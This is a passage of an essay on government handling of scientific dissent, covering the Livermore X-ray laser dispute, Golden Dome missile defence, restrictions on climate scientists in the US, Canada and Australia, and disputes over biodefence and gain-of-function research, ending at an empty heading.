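Batzel, the manager who had pressed Tamplin in 1969 to revise his paper on nuclear power, argued that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist", and that Woodruff's letter to Nitze went outside the proper channels by discussing budgets. He let Woodruff make his case in person, and Woodruff and Nitze talked for about two hours in February 1985. Woodruff also saw Keyworth briefly, but he never reached McFarlane on the subject. He left Nitze nothing in writing, so an official who wanted to pass the matter on could have copied Teller's letter but would have had to rely on memory for Woodruff's objections.

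Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985. He said the laboratory then reduced him to entry-level status, and in April 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran Livermore. He had wanted to settle the matter inside the university, but newspapers reported it that October. The university then promised him a job of "suitable" status, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading 'Star Wars' Data*. In the newspaper's *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, Energy Secretary John Herrington said that Woodruff's criticism had damaged the laboratory and that opponents of Star Wars were exploiting it.

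### What the inquiries found

The Energy Department asked two physicists to investigate. George Dacey had been president of another weapons laboratory, and Foster had run Livermore in the 1960s, before he misdescribed the Safeguard report. Both concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken only for themselves. The officials who received the claims told Foster they had not been misled. Dacey thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's views in writing.

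GAO's findings were awkward for Woodruff. About two weeks after drafting his first letter, he sent Keyworth and others a memorandum saying that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. He and his staff also made statements about the laser's prospects that resembled many of Teller's. The Livermore scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about who was right.

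But GAO did not try to judge the physics. It measured Teller's statements against the laboratory's official ones. That comparison could show that the laboratory was also optimistic, but not that the optimism was justified. GAO also did not examine Woodruff's grievance. Representative Pete Stark called the report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased", according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), and GAO refused to retract it.

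Woodruff's case is weakest on the 1983 letter and much stronger on the claim about a desk-sized weapon. Batzel himself told Congress in February 1986 that there were "no data at this stage" to support that claim. Woodruff's successor told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not. No country is known to have built such a laser.

Keyworth and Nitze were cleared to read Woodruff's letters, but the letters were not sent because his director controlled what went out under the laboratory's name. This makes the case partly one of a closed channel. Secrecy did more to keep everyone else from judging the dispute. When *Science* reported in 1985 that faulty calibration had cast doubt on a test, officials said they could not comment because the research was secret, but added that they were satisfied with its progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research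 Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab*. Outsiders could not examine the fault themselves, and even GAO had to replace dates and measurements with vague phrases in brackets.

### Physicists outside the programme

The American Physical Society partly overcame this problem in its 1987 study of lasers and particle beams as missile defences by assembling specialists with access to secret results. The government reviewed the text before publication. The specialists concluded that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and that the X-ray laser still needed tests of its basic physics. Even with good progress, it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether such weapons could work and survive an attack.

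Officials could not dismiss the study as a personnel quarrel, because it came from a professional society and did not rest on one man's memory of a disputed test. In an interview quoted in Bloembergen's letter to The Scientist, Teller complained that the Society had refused to print replies from Star Wars scientists alongside the study. Printing them would have helped readers, although the programme's scientists had plenty of other ways to reach the government. Some supporters also set up new organisations to make their case, such as the George C. Marshall Institute, which later turned to disputing climate science.

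Other academics refused to take part. From 1985 several thousand scientists and engineers, many of them in leading physics departments, signed a pledge not to seek or accept Star Wars money. Refusing the money kept them independent of the sponsor, but it also denied them an inside view of the work. The pledge showed Congress and the public that many physicists did not support the programme, though it could not stop the research, which went on mainly in weapons laboratories and companies.

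### Critics on the payroll

The earlier critics' independence is also open to question. According to Matias's (2026) essay on *Strange Stability*, the historian Benjamin Wilson argues in the book that many Cold War advisers called for arms control in public while working for weapons makers in private. Bethe and Garwin both had contracts with weapons makers when their 1968 article appeared. Wilson also found that their first draft supported the system and that the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it.

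Wilson calls the advisers' outlook "development without deployment", meaning that research would continue, and pay them, as long as nobody insisted on building the result. Some of the 1969 testimony fits this. Bethe called Sentinel's components ["well designed"](Time) and accepted short-range interceptors for missile silos, while MacDonald wanted more research on a better system. Wilson also says the advisers supplied the concepts, such as "stability", that everyone else used to judge nuclear weapons, and so helped decide which objections sounded serious.

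The contracts are a good reason to doubt that the scientists were disinterested and only the Pentagon was self-interested. They cast less doubt on what the scientists said about decoys, because a balloon's path through space does not depend on who pays the physicist. They matter more for questions that physics cannot settle, including whether the country should have kept developing such weapons.

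### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against missiles from any enemy, including Russia and China. Moric (2025) reports in *Dome of Delusion* that Israel's Iron Dome had impressed Trump, and the plan became Golden Dome. Iron Dome is a poor precedent because it stops short-range rockets that travel at about one kilometre a second, while a long-range warhead travels at more than seven and may arrive among decoys.

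The American Physical Society's revised study came out a month after the order. It asked only whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched together, within 15 years. In 20 tests since 1999, American interceptors had hit their targets 11 times, under scripted conditions. Suppose that each had the same chance in a war and that their failures were independent:

chance of stopping one warhead with four interceptors = 1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96 per cent

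chance of stopping all of ten warheads = 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66 per cent

That would use 40 of the 44 interceptors and still leave about a one in three chance of losing a city. The real risk is probably higher, because the same decoy balloon could draw several interceptors away from a warhead, so their failures are not independent. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures.

Golden Dome would also put interceptors in orbit, to hit missiles while their engines burn and before they release any decoys. This avoids the decoy problem of 1968, but orbiting interceptors keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the Society's estimate that stopping one modern solid-fuel missile would take at least 1,600 interceptors. Wilkins multiplies this by about 750 Russian and Chinese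 missiles to get 1.2 million interceptors, which is too crude, since interceptors that are out of reach of one launch site may be within reach of another.

Among supporters, the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* blames the weakness of present defences on unsteady funding and changing political priorities. AFPC's *Defense Dossier* (2025) says the country can now build a comprehensive system if it chooses to. Neither explains how an interceptor would recognise a warhead. The Society also lists official reviews that raised the same problem in 2010, 2011 and 2012, and notes that the Missile Defense Agency took seven years to release even a summary of the first.

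A better reply is that an imperfect defence can still be useful. An enemy planning to fire a few missiles as a threat might hold back if it could not be sure that any would get through. Yaffe, a Pentagon official, told the Senate that missile defences deter attacks as well as stop them. The Society's study does not address this point because it deliberately left out deterrence. It does warn that Russia and China react to a defence long before it works, by building more missiles and finding new ways around it. On the other side of the debate, Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Defending America* that earlier presidents limited American defences in the hope of better relations with both countries.

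Golden Dome's managers now say that they will first defend against a strike on American leaders or an attack by a country such as North Korea. Lamb and Grego (2026), two leaders of the study, argue in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that even this smaller task is beyond the present system, because North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles with multiple warheads and sophisticated countermeasures.

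Outsiders again have trouble checking the official case. In 2025 the Pentagon forbade officials to talk about Golden Dome (Novelly, 2026, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that Golden Dome could cost as much as $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The programme's leader, General Guetlein, replied that the estimate was based on bad data, but most of the details needed for a better one are still secret.

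Secrecy around Golden Dome has not stopped Congress from questioning it. By October, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported that senior senators had doubts about its cost and effectiveness. In November, Senate appropriators cut deeply into a $17 billion request for the programme in a draft bill. But according to *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026), the Republican-led committee objected to the administration's reliance on a special budget procedure, which it said "threatens" the programme's success. The committee wanted missile defence to work, and its complaint did not address the physicists' objection.

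## Climate scientists and energy policy, 1988 to 2026

Climate science has few official secrets because researchers publish their temperature records and models. A government that dislikes the results cannot classify them the way the Pentagon classifies details of a missile interceptor, but it can still decide what its own scientists tell the public and whose advice it asks for. In these disputes, governments were protecting the production and use of coal, oil and gas rather than a weapon.

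In June 1988 James Hansen, who ran NASA's climate laboratory in New York, told a Senate committee he was 99 per cent certain that the recent warming was not a natural variation. Many climatologists expected greenhouse gases to warm the planet but thought Hansen was claiming too much too soon, so at first he disagreed with colleagues as well as with government policy. Most of them came to agree with him over the next two decades. His main forecast from that year somewhat overestimated the warming, largely because some greenhouse gases built up more slowly than he had assumed, but the planet has kept warming broadly as he said it would.

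### Edits to official documents

In May 1989 Hansen was due to testify again before a subcommittee chaired by Senator Al Gore. The Office of Management and Budget, which clears officials' testimony for the White House, added a caveat that his predictions should be treated as estimates from evolving computer models, not as reliable forecasts. Hansen alerted Gore, who asked him about the change at the hearing, and it drew far more attention than the original wording would have. A White House spokesman blamed an official several levels down.

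Hansen objected because the new passage attributed to him a scientific judgement he did not hold. He did not dispute the office's right to make the routine check that testimony agrees with policy.

Under President George W. Bush the editing became more systematic. Philip Cooney, a lawyer who had worked for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, became chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality. In 2007 a House committee counted at least 294 edits that he and his colleagues had made to a single plan for climate research, all of which exaggerated the uncertainties or played down the human role in warming. The editing had already become public in 2005, when Rick Piltz, who had resigned from the government's climate research programme, gave marked-up drafts to *The New York Times*. Cooney left the White House within days and went to work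 for ExxonMobil.

Cooney told Congress that he had relied on a 2001 report by the National Academy of Sciences. That report did list serious uncertainties, but it also concluded that human activities were causing temperatures to rise, a conclusion his edits tended to obscure.

### NASA's press office

In December 2005 National Public Radio asked to interview Hansen, and NASA's press office refused. Fourteen senators later asked for an investigation into this and other complaints. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) drew on interviews with 59 people and more than 10,000 pages of documents. It concluded that from autumn 2004 to early 2006 the headquarters press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in its news releases and its handling of interviews.

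A scientist's draft news release normally went from a research centre to headquarters, where staff checked its accuracy and style. But almost all the career press officers at headquarters said they understood that someone had to carry climate drafts by hand to one political appointee. The White House press office received advance copies, which the appointees said were only for information. One employee recalled an appointee saying, "It's our job to make the President look good."

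The appointees replied that the drafts were badly written and too technical for the public. The inspector general found the scientists and career press officers more persuasive, partly because all 15 interviewed press officers who had worked on climate news agreed that the office treated the subject differently. The office had turned down the radio interview partly because it feared Hansen would talk about policy. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, stood by his press chief and dismissed what he called "unsupported allegations", according to SpaceNews.

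The inspector general found no credible evidence that NASA's leaders or the White House had ordered any of this. But the White House science office never answered requests for further interviews, so investigators could not fully test that conclusion. The investigators found no interference with the research itself. In a separate audit of four NASA centres, none of the 287 authors surveyed knew of managers suppressing anyone's research.

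Hansen and his colleagues could therefore publish what they liked in journals, but the press office restricted the news releases and interviews through which most people would hear about their work. After congressional staff and reporters exposed these restrictions, NASA replaced them with a new media policy in March 2006. Hansen ran his laboratory until he retired in 2013.

### Canada's media rules

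The best measurements of such controls come from Canada under Stephen Harper, the Conservative prime minister from 2006 to 2015. Harper called the country an emerging energy superpower, largely because of Alberta's oil sands. Extracting and processing them releases a great deal of carbon dioxide.

In 2007 the environment ministry, Environment Canada, adopted its first formal rules for dealing with journalists. *Media Relations Protocol* (Quinn, 2010), the slides that introduced the rules, noted that interviews sometimes resulted in "surprises to Minister and Senior Management" and called for "one department, one voice". Scientists had to tell headquarters when a reporter called. Press officers could then let the scientist reply with "approved lines", answer the question themselves, or refer it to the minister's office or another department. According to the slides, scientists would still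 be encouraged to discuss their results.

Many large organisations have similar rules. In Canada, much of the damage from the rules came from delay, because the most prominent news outlets often needed an answer the same day. In an internal analysis leaked by an employee, the ministry found that coverage of its climate science had fallen by more than 80 per cent. Four scientists who regularly spoke for the government on the subject appeared in 99 newspaper clippings in the first nine months of 2007, but in only 12 in the same months of 2008.

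The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since climate change was unusually prominent in 2007, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research, published a major report. But the news cycle alone is unlikely to explain a fall of almost nine-tenths. The ministry told Canwest News Service that it had responded to 254 climate requests in 2008 and 428 in 2009, according to Global News' *Climate-change scientists feel ‘muzzled’ by Ottawa*. It did not say how many responses came from a scientist.

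Natural Resources Canada also required advance approval for any interview about climate change or the oil sands, and for any interview with a national or foreign news outlet, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Fed muzzling of tax-funded scientists under investigation*. By contrast, government emails cited in Our World's *Scientists denounce climate change denial censorship* suggest that oil and gas lobbyists could approach federal scientists directly.

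### What Canadian scientists reported

In June 2013 a polling firm, Environics, surveyed federal scientists for their union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC). It invited 15,398 members to take part, and 4,069 did. PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) gives the wording of the questions as well as the results:

- 90 per cent said they were not allowed to speak "freely and without constraints" to the media about their work.
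- 86 per cent did not think they could tell the public about a harmful departmental decision without fear of censure or retaliation.
- 48 per cent were aware of cases in which their department had withheld information and so misled the public, industry, the media or officials.
- 37 per cent said that press officers or managers had stopped them from answering a question within their expertise in the past five years.
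- 24 per cent said that someone had often or sometimes asked them to leave out or alter technical information or conclusions in a government document for non-scientific reasons.

Newspapers mostly quoted the 90 per cent. It is the weakest of these figures because few employees anywhere are allowed to speak to reporters without constraints. Many of the 48 per cent may have been thinking of the same few cases. The last two figures are better evidence because they describe what happened to the respondents themselves.

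The union had an interest in alarming results, and scientists with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. The published margin of error, 1.6 percentage points, does not account for this bias. But 37 per cent of the respondents is about 1,500 people, which would be about a tenth of everyone invited even if none of the 11,000 who did not answer the survey had ever had to turn away a reporter.

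An independent inquiry by Suzanne Legault, the federal Information Commissioner, supported the survey. She spent almost five years examining how five science institutions had treated their researchers between 2002 and 2014. In February 2018 she found that the institutions had applied their policies in a way that did not meet the public's need for information, though she had no objection to the policies as written. She also observed fear among public servants that matched the "chill" in the survey. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2017-2018 Annexes* summarises her findings.

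By then Harper had lost the October 2015 election, and the new government had lifted many of the restrictions. The union repeated its survey, so the two periods can be compared. PIPSC's *A science roadmap for Canada's future* reports the share of scientists each group had asked to alter or omit findings for non-scientific reasons.

| Source of the request | 2013 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers or supervisors | 22% | 13% | 13% |
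| Business or industry | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| Political staff | 15% | 5% | 8% |

Requests from political staff fell by two-thirds after the change of government, as one would expect if Harper's ministers had been behind many of them. Requests from managers were more common throughout and fell less. Some managers may have been guessing what a minister would want, but others were probably just cautious and would have stayed so under the new government.

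It is less clear that the Harper government restricted scientists to protect the oil industry. In two of the best-known cases, officials kept Scott Dallimore from giving interviews about a flood 13,000 years ago, and Kristi Miller could not discuss her research on salmon. The flood research posed no threat to energy companies. The government seems to have wanted control over everything its employees said, and to have been especially strict about climate and the oil sands.

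### Australia's research agency

Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, had disputes of this kind under both main parties. In 2006 Graeme Pearman, who had led its atmospheric research, said managers had censored him at least six times in a year while the conservative government was resisting limits on emissions. In 2009, while a Labor government was trying to set up a market in emission permits, CSIRO held back a paper by one of its economists, Clive Spash, who argued that such markets would not work. Spash resigned. He wanted stronger action on climate change, and the dispute was over his criticism of the government's chosen method.

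In 2016 CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, planned deep cuts to climate research, including the jobs of many scientists who had helped establish that the climate was changing. He argued that this question was settled and that scientists should now work on how to respond. After an international protest, CSIRO kept a smaller climate centre.

### Promoting a minority view

A government can also look for scientists who disagree with the inconvenient ones, as Stalin did when he backed Lysenko against the geneticists. In the United States, the George C. Marshall Institute offered such scientists a base. Three physicists founded it in 1984 to defend Reagan's missile shield: Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences; William Nierenberg, a former head of a leading oceanographic institute; and Robert Jastrow, who had founded the laboratory that Hansen now ran.

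In 1989 the institute issued a report that blamed most of the warming on the sun, and its founders briefed White House officials on it. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found that the report had reproduced the part of a figure by Hansen's group that showed carbon dioxide alone fitting the temperature record poorly, but had left out the part that showed carbon dioxide, volcanoes and the sun together fitting it well. Oreskes and Conway think the founders acted mainly out of fear that environmental regulation would lead to socialism, although the institute later took money from ExxonMobil.

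The Trump administration went further in 2025 and commissioned a minority report itself, aimed at the endangerment finding, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. In 2007 the Supreme Court had ruled that these gases count as pollutants under the Clean Air Act and told the EPA to decide whether they were dangerous, as Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?* explains. The finding became the basis for the EPA's later limits on emissions from vehicles, power plants and oil wells. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency, and in another order he gave the EPA 30 days to recommend what to do about the finding.

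In the spring of 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five authors for a "Climate Working Group": atmospheric scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer, climatologist Judith Curry, physicist Steven Koonin and economist Ross McKitrick. Wright wanted them to provide "balance" against the consensus, according to the lawsuit that the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) later brought with the Union of Concerned Scientists. The White House had recently dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, the government's regular review of climate change, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) notes.

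The five first met on 11 April and had an initial deadline of 30 April. They sent a draft to the EPA in May, and the Energy Department published the report on 29 July. The EPA cited it at least 16 times when it proposed to repeal the finding.

### The rebuttals and the emails

Within weeks 85 climate scientists had replied with *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025), which argues that the evidence of harm has only grown stronger since 2009 and compares the panel's approach to the tobacco industry's. Some scientists the panel cited also complained. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist, told Inside Climate News (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*) that the panel had correctly used her work to show that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide. But it had left out her finding that wheat and rice grown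 with twice the present amount of carbon dioxide had about 10 per cent less protein and 30 per cent less of the B vitamins.

Eight of the Energy Department's own experts had raised similar objections before publication. *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* (Waldman, 2026) quotes one who found it "misleading" to discuss faster plant growth without the drawbacks. Travis Fisher, the official who organised the panel, told its members he had a "hunch that most comments will be rejected". McKitrick says the panel went through all the comments carefully and revised the draft.

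These comments became public through the lawsuit. Under a 1972 law, outside committees that advise the government must meet openly, keep public records and have a balanced membership. The Energy Department argued that the panel was exempt because it had only exchanged facts and reviewed literature. Judge William Young rejected that argument in September 2025, and in January 2026 he declared the department had broken the law. By then it had released more than 68,000 pages.

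The plaintiffs chose which emails to publicise, but some are hard to explain innocently. An Energy Department official told the panel that its "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Newly Disclosed Records Show Trump Administration’s Unlawful Actions* (2026). Spencer hoped the report would raise "reasonable scientific doubt" about the finding. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), Koonin asked a colleague for a private email address because his university account might be open to disclosure requests.

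Spencer replied that nobody had put pressure on the panel over its conclusions, and that governments use IPCC reports to support policy in the same way. He is right that a report can be sound even if officials commissioned it to support a policy. But five authors wrote the panel's report in a few weeks, and the organisers kept the process secret. Hundreds of authors spend years on an IPCC report, and outside experts can read and criticise the drafts.

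The haste also makes the report a poor test of the sceptics' case. Andrew Dessler, who led the rebuttal, called the five the "gold standard of climate skepticism" and concluded that if this was their best, no legitimate case existed. But one of the five had suggested a preface asking readers for "a break" because they had only seven weeks. A longer schedule and open review would have given them a fairer chance, although that might not have suited the officials who wanted the report for a rule they were already writing.

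### The repeal

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, along with all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. In a footnote, it said it was "not relying" on the panel's report for any part of the decision. It argued instead that the Clean Air Act did not allow it to regulate pollution to address global climate change, and that it therefore did not need to settle any scientific dispute. It also said that cutting emissions from American vehicles would be futile because those emissions were too small a share of the world's total.

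The climate scientists had discredited the report but had not saved the finding. One panel member had foreseen this the previous April, writing that the lawyers seemed to think they could "win this fight without the science". The EPA told Inside Climate News that it had not had any dealings with the panel. That is difficult to reconcile with the Energy Department's emails, in which officials relayed deadlines from the EPA and assured the authors that the EPA would wait for their work. Judge Young dismissed the EPA from the lawsuit because he saw no persuasive evidence that it had broken the advisory committee law, which is a narrower question than whether it had dealt with the panel.

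The legal argument could have longer-lasting effects than a scientific one. A later administration could revise a scientific conclusion, but if the courts agree that the Act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, later presidents could not use the Act to regulate them, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program points out.

Health and environmental groups, 24 states and others have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the court put off the main arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions. In July many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. They objected that the EPA had replaced the panel's report with a new analysis of futility, whose data and methods the public had had no chance to examine. Menton, a lawyer who supports the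 repeal, thinks they are stalling until a new president can reverse it. Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) reported that by mid-August the court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments. The EPA did not wait for a ruling, and by September it was also weakening the rules for power plants, according to *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026) by Earthjustice, one of the groups suing.

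### The EPA employees who objected

The administration treated critics inside the EPA much more harshly than NASA had treated Hansen. On 30 June 2025 more than 170 employees signed a public "declaration of dissent" by name, and about 100 others signed anonymously. They accused the agency's leaders of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters, dismantling its research office and creating a culture of fear. Three days later the EPA put about 140 signatories on leave while it investigated. It later fired several, some of whom appealed to the board that hears federal employment disputes.

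The EPA said it had "zero tolerance" for civil servants who undermined or sabotaged the administration's agenda, and complained that the signers of the letter had used their official titles. It did not show that any of them had obstructed its work. Refusing to carry out policy would have been hard to defend, because elected leaders are entitled to have their policies carried out.

The anonymous signatures are direct evidence of self-censorship. They show that the signers feared a penalty, but not how many others stayed silent. Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts* found the same reluctance among federal employees and researchers who depended on federal grants.

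### The sceptics' complaint

Climate sceptics say they are the ones the system has marginalised. They argue that a small group of like-minded researchers review one another's papers, write the official assessments and treat disagreement as bad faith. One member of the 2025 panel told colleagues that the assessment system was "really broken" and needed a purge.

They can point to real evidence. In emails taken from a British university in 2009, the climatologist Phil Jones told a colleague he would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if he had to redefine what counted as peer-reviewed literature. McKitrick had co-written one of them. In 2014 the Swedish meteorologist Lennart Bengtsson joined the advisory council of a sceptical think tank and resigned within weeks, citing pressure from colleagues. In 2015 a Democratic congressman, Raúl Grijalva, asked seven universities for the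 funding records and correspondence of academics who had questioned climate science or policy, including Christy and Curry. The American Meteorological Society warned that this would have a chilling effect, and Grijalva conceded that asking for the correspondence had gone too far.

The IPCC report did discuss both papers in the end. An inquiry led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant, cleared the British scientists of dishonesty but criticised their lack of openness. Sceptics have also had more access than the complaint suggests. Christy was a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 report and has often testified to Congress. In the 1990s he and Spencer were best known for satellite measurements that seemed to show the atmosphere was hardly warming. Other scientists took the measurements seriously enough to look for errors, and found that the satellites' drifting orbits had hidden part of the warming.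 Christy and Spencer corrected their temperature record and kept their posts.

Martin's test compares dissenters with peers who have similar records. By that test, Bengtsson and the academics on Grijalva's list have a reasonable grievance about how they were treated. This does not mean that their colleagues rejected the sceptics' main scientific claims unfairly. Researchers had examined many of those claims closely, and the satellite measurements had once been among the best evidence for them.

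### One finding under two presidents

The endangerment finding has drawn internal objections under presidents with opposite policies. In March 2009, as the Obama administration prepared the finding, EPA economist Alan Carlin wrote a long sceptical critique. His supervisor refused to forward it because his comments "do not help the legal or policy case for this decision", and told him to stop working on climate change. The agency replied that Carlin was not a climate scientist and had had other chances to give his views. Much of his critique was weak, and some of it came from sceptics' blogs, but the supervisor's stated reason for holding it back was that it did not suit the policy. In 2011 the EPA's inspector general found that the agency's review of the science behind the finding had not met all the government's rules, but did not question the science itself.

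Sixteen years later, a cabinet secretary gave a commission to sceptics with similar objections, and the EPA suspended employees who accused it of ignoring the consensus. The change of policy can explain this reversal, but a change in scientific opinion cannot, because most specialists rejected the sceptics' view in both years. Policy also explains why CSIRO held back Spash, who was not a sceptic. In climate science, governments have sidelined people who disagreed with their policy, and have tolerated or even sponsored people who disagreed with the scientific consensus when that was useful to them.

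The penalties have been unequal, however. Carlin lost an assignment but stayed at the agency until he retired, while several people who signed the 2025 letter lost their jobs.

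## Biodefence and dangerous pathogen research, 2001 to 2026

The administration that commissioned a report from climate sceptics in 2025 also backed scientists who wanted to stop experiments that make germs more dangerous. Their scientific position was much stronger than the climate panel's. Several were leading specialists, and they had been making their case for more than a decade. For most of that time the government had paid for the experiments as a defence against terrorists and pandemics.

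### The anthrax letters and the microbiologists' protest

The United States kept a defensive research programme after it renounced germ weapons in 1969. In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, although a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

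Congress had responded long before then by increasing biodefence funding. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that pays for most research on germs, spent $42 million on biodefence in 2001 and $1.6 billion in 2004.

In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter to the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, all 758 signatories had either received NIH grants for work on bacteria and fungi or helped to award them. They complained that money for germs like anthrax, which rarely make Americans ill, had increased fifteenfold since 2001. UCSF (2005) reported that grants to study the model microbes biologists use to learn how bacteria work had fallen by 41 per cent over the same period. Down To Earth reported a 27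 per cent fall for germs that cause disease but are not likely weapons. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers University biologist who organised the letter, called it a "no-confidence vote".

The signatories also appealed to the national interest. In a passage quoted by OpEdNews, they warned that the next breakthroughs might happen "only outside the United States".

NIAID answered within two weeks. In NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), officials argued that the biodefence money was an addition, which would have gone to another department if the NIH had not received it. The institute's other spending had risen by more than half since 2000. They also found real faults in the letter's figures:

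- It compared a five-year period with one of four years and four months.
- It counted grants from only four of the review panels that handled bacterial physiology, when the institute was using as many as 30.
- It searched grant summaries for the names of diseases, and many summaries that mention plague describe research on something else.

The unequal periods alone would produce a fall of only about 13 per cent, so they cannot explain a fall of 41 per cent, though the missing panels might. NIAID's own totals do not settle the question either, because they include AIDS, asthma and everything else the institute studies, and could have risen while basic bacteriology shrank.

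The institute's table of grants supports a milder version of the complaint. Between 2001 and 2005 its biodefence grants rose from 95 to an estimated 887, while all its other grants rose from 3,242 to 3,280. Biodefence accounted for about 95 per cent of the growth. Some of this growth was relabelling, since NIAID now counted drug-resistant tuberculosis and salmonella as biodefence. Even so, microbiologists looking for new money had good reason to describe the germs they studied as security threats.

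Nobody seems to have punished the signatories, though most of them depended on the NIH. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that another 77 scientists on the agency's own staff joined the criticism, and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers. The biodefence budget did not change.

### The bird flu papers

The letter was about money, but research on dangerous germs can also create new dangers. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person, and the teams wanted to know whether it could gain that ability. Ron Fouchier led the Dutch team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin. Fouchier told a conference that the result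 was "very bad news", as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press seized on the story.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether journals should publish the results. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised that journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The following month, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

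The board soon came under pressure. At the end of a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. A few days later the American government asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board reversed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's.

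The board said that new information had changed its view of the risks and benefits. One member, Ken Berns, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said that nobody had found a workable way to send the missing details to the people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job.

Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, wrote to the NIH that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred" (quoted in CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*). He thought they cared more about getting the government out of a dilemma than about weighing the risks. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* explains that officials had also effectively removed the option of partial publication, so members had to choose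 between publishing everything and nothing. The NIH denied steering the board (CityNews, 2012).

Osterholm's own vote for Kawaoka's paper suggests that the new information mattered, at least in that case. But removing the option of partial publication probably decided the vote on the other paper, because every member had recommended that option three months earlier. The NIH had paid for the experiments, and its staff arranged the meeting at which members judged them.

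### Accidents and a pause

The critics made more progress after a series of accidents. In 2014 the government's leading laboratories admitted that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved altered viruses, but they made it hard to argue that the best laboratories did not make mistakes.

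That summer a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic germs until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and a colleague had already argued that the work failed a basic ethical test. Under the Nuremberg Code, they wrote, an experiment that puts lives at risk must offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method could provide (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014, *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*). A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was safe and essential, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to calculate.

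In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that the phrase covers research that gives an organism any new or improved property, and that this ambiguity confused the debate for a decade.

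### Estimating the deaths

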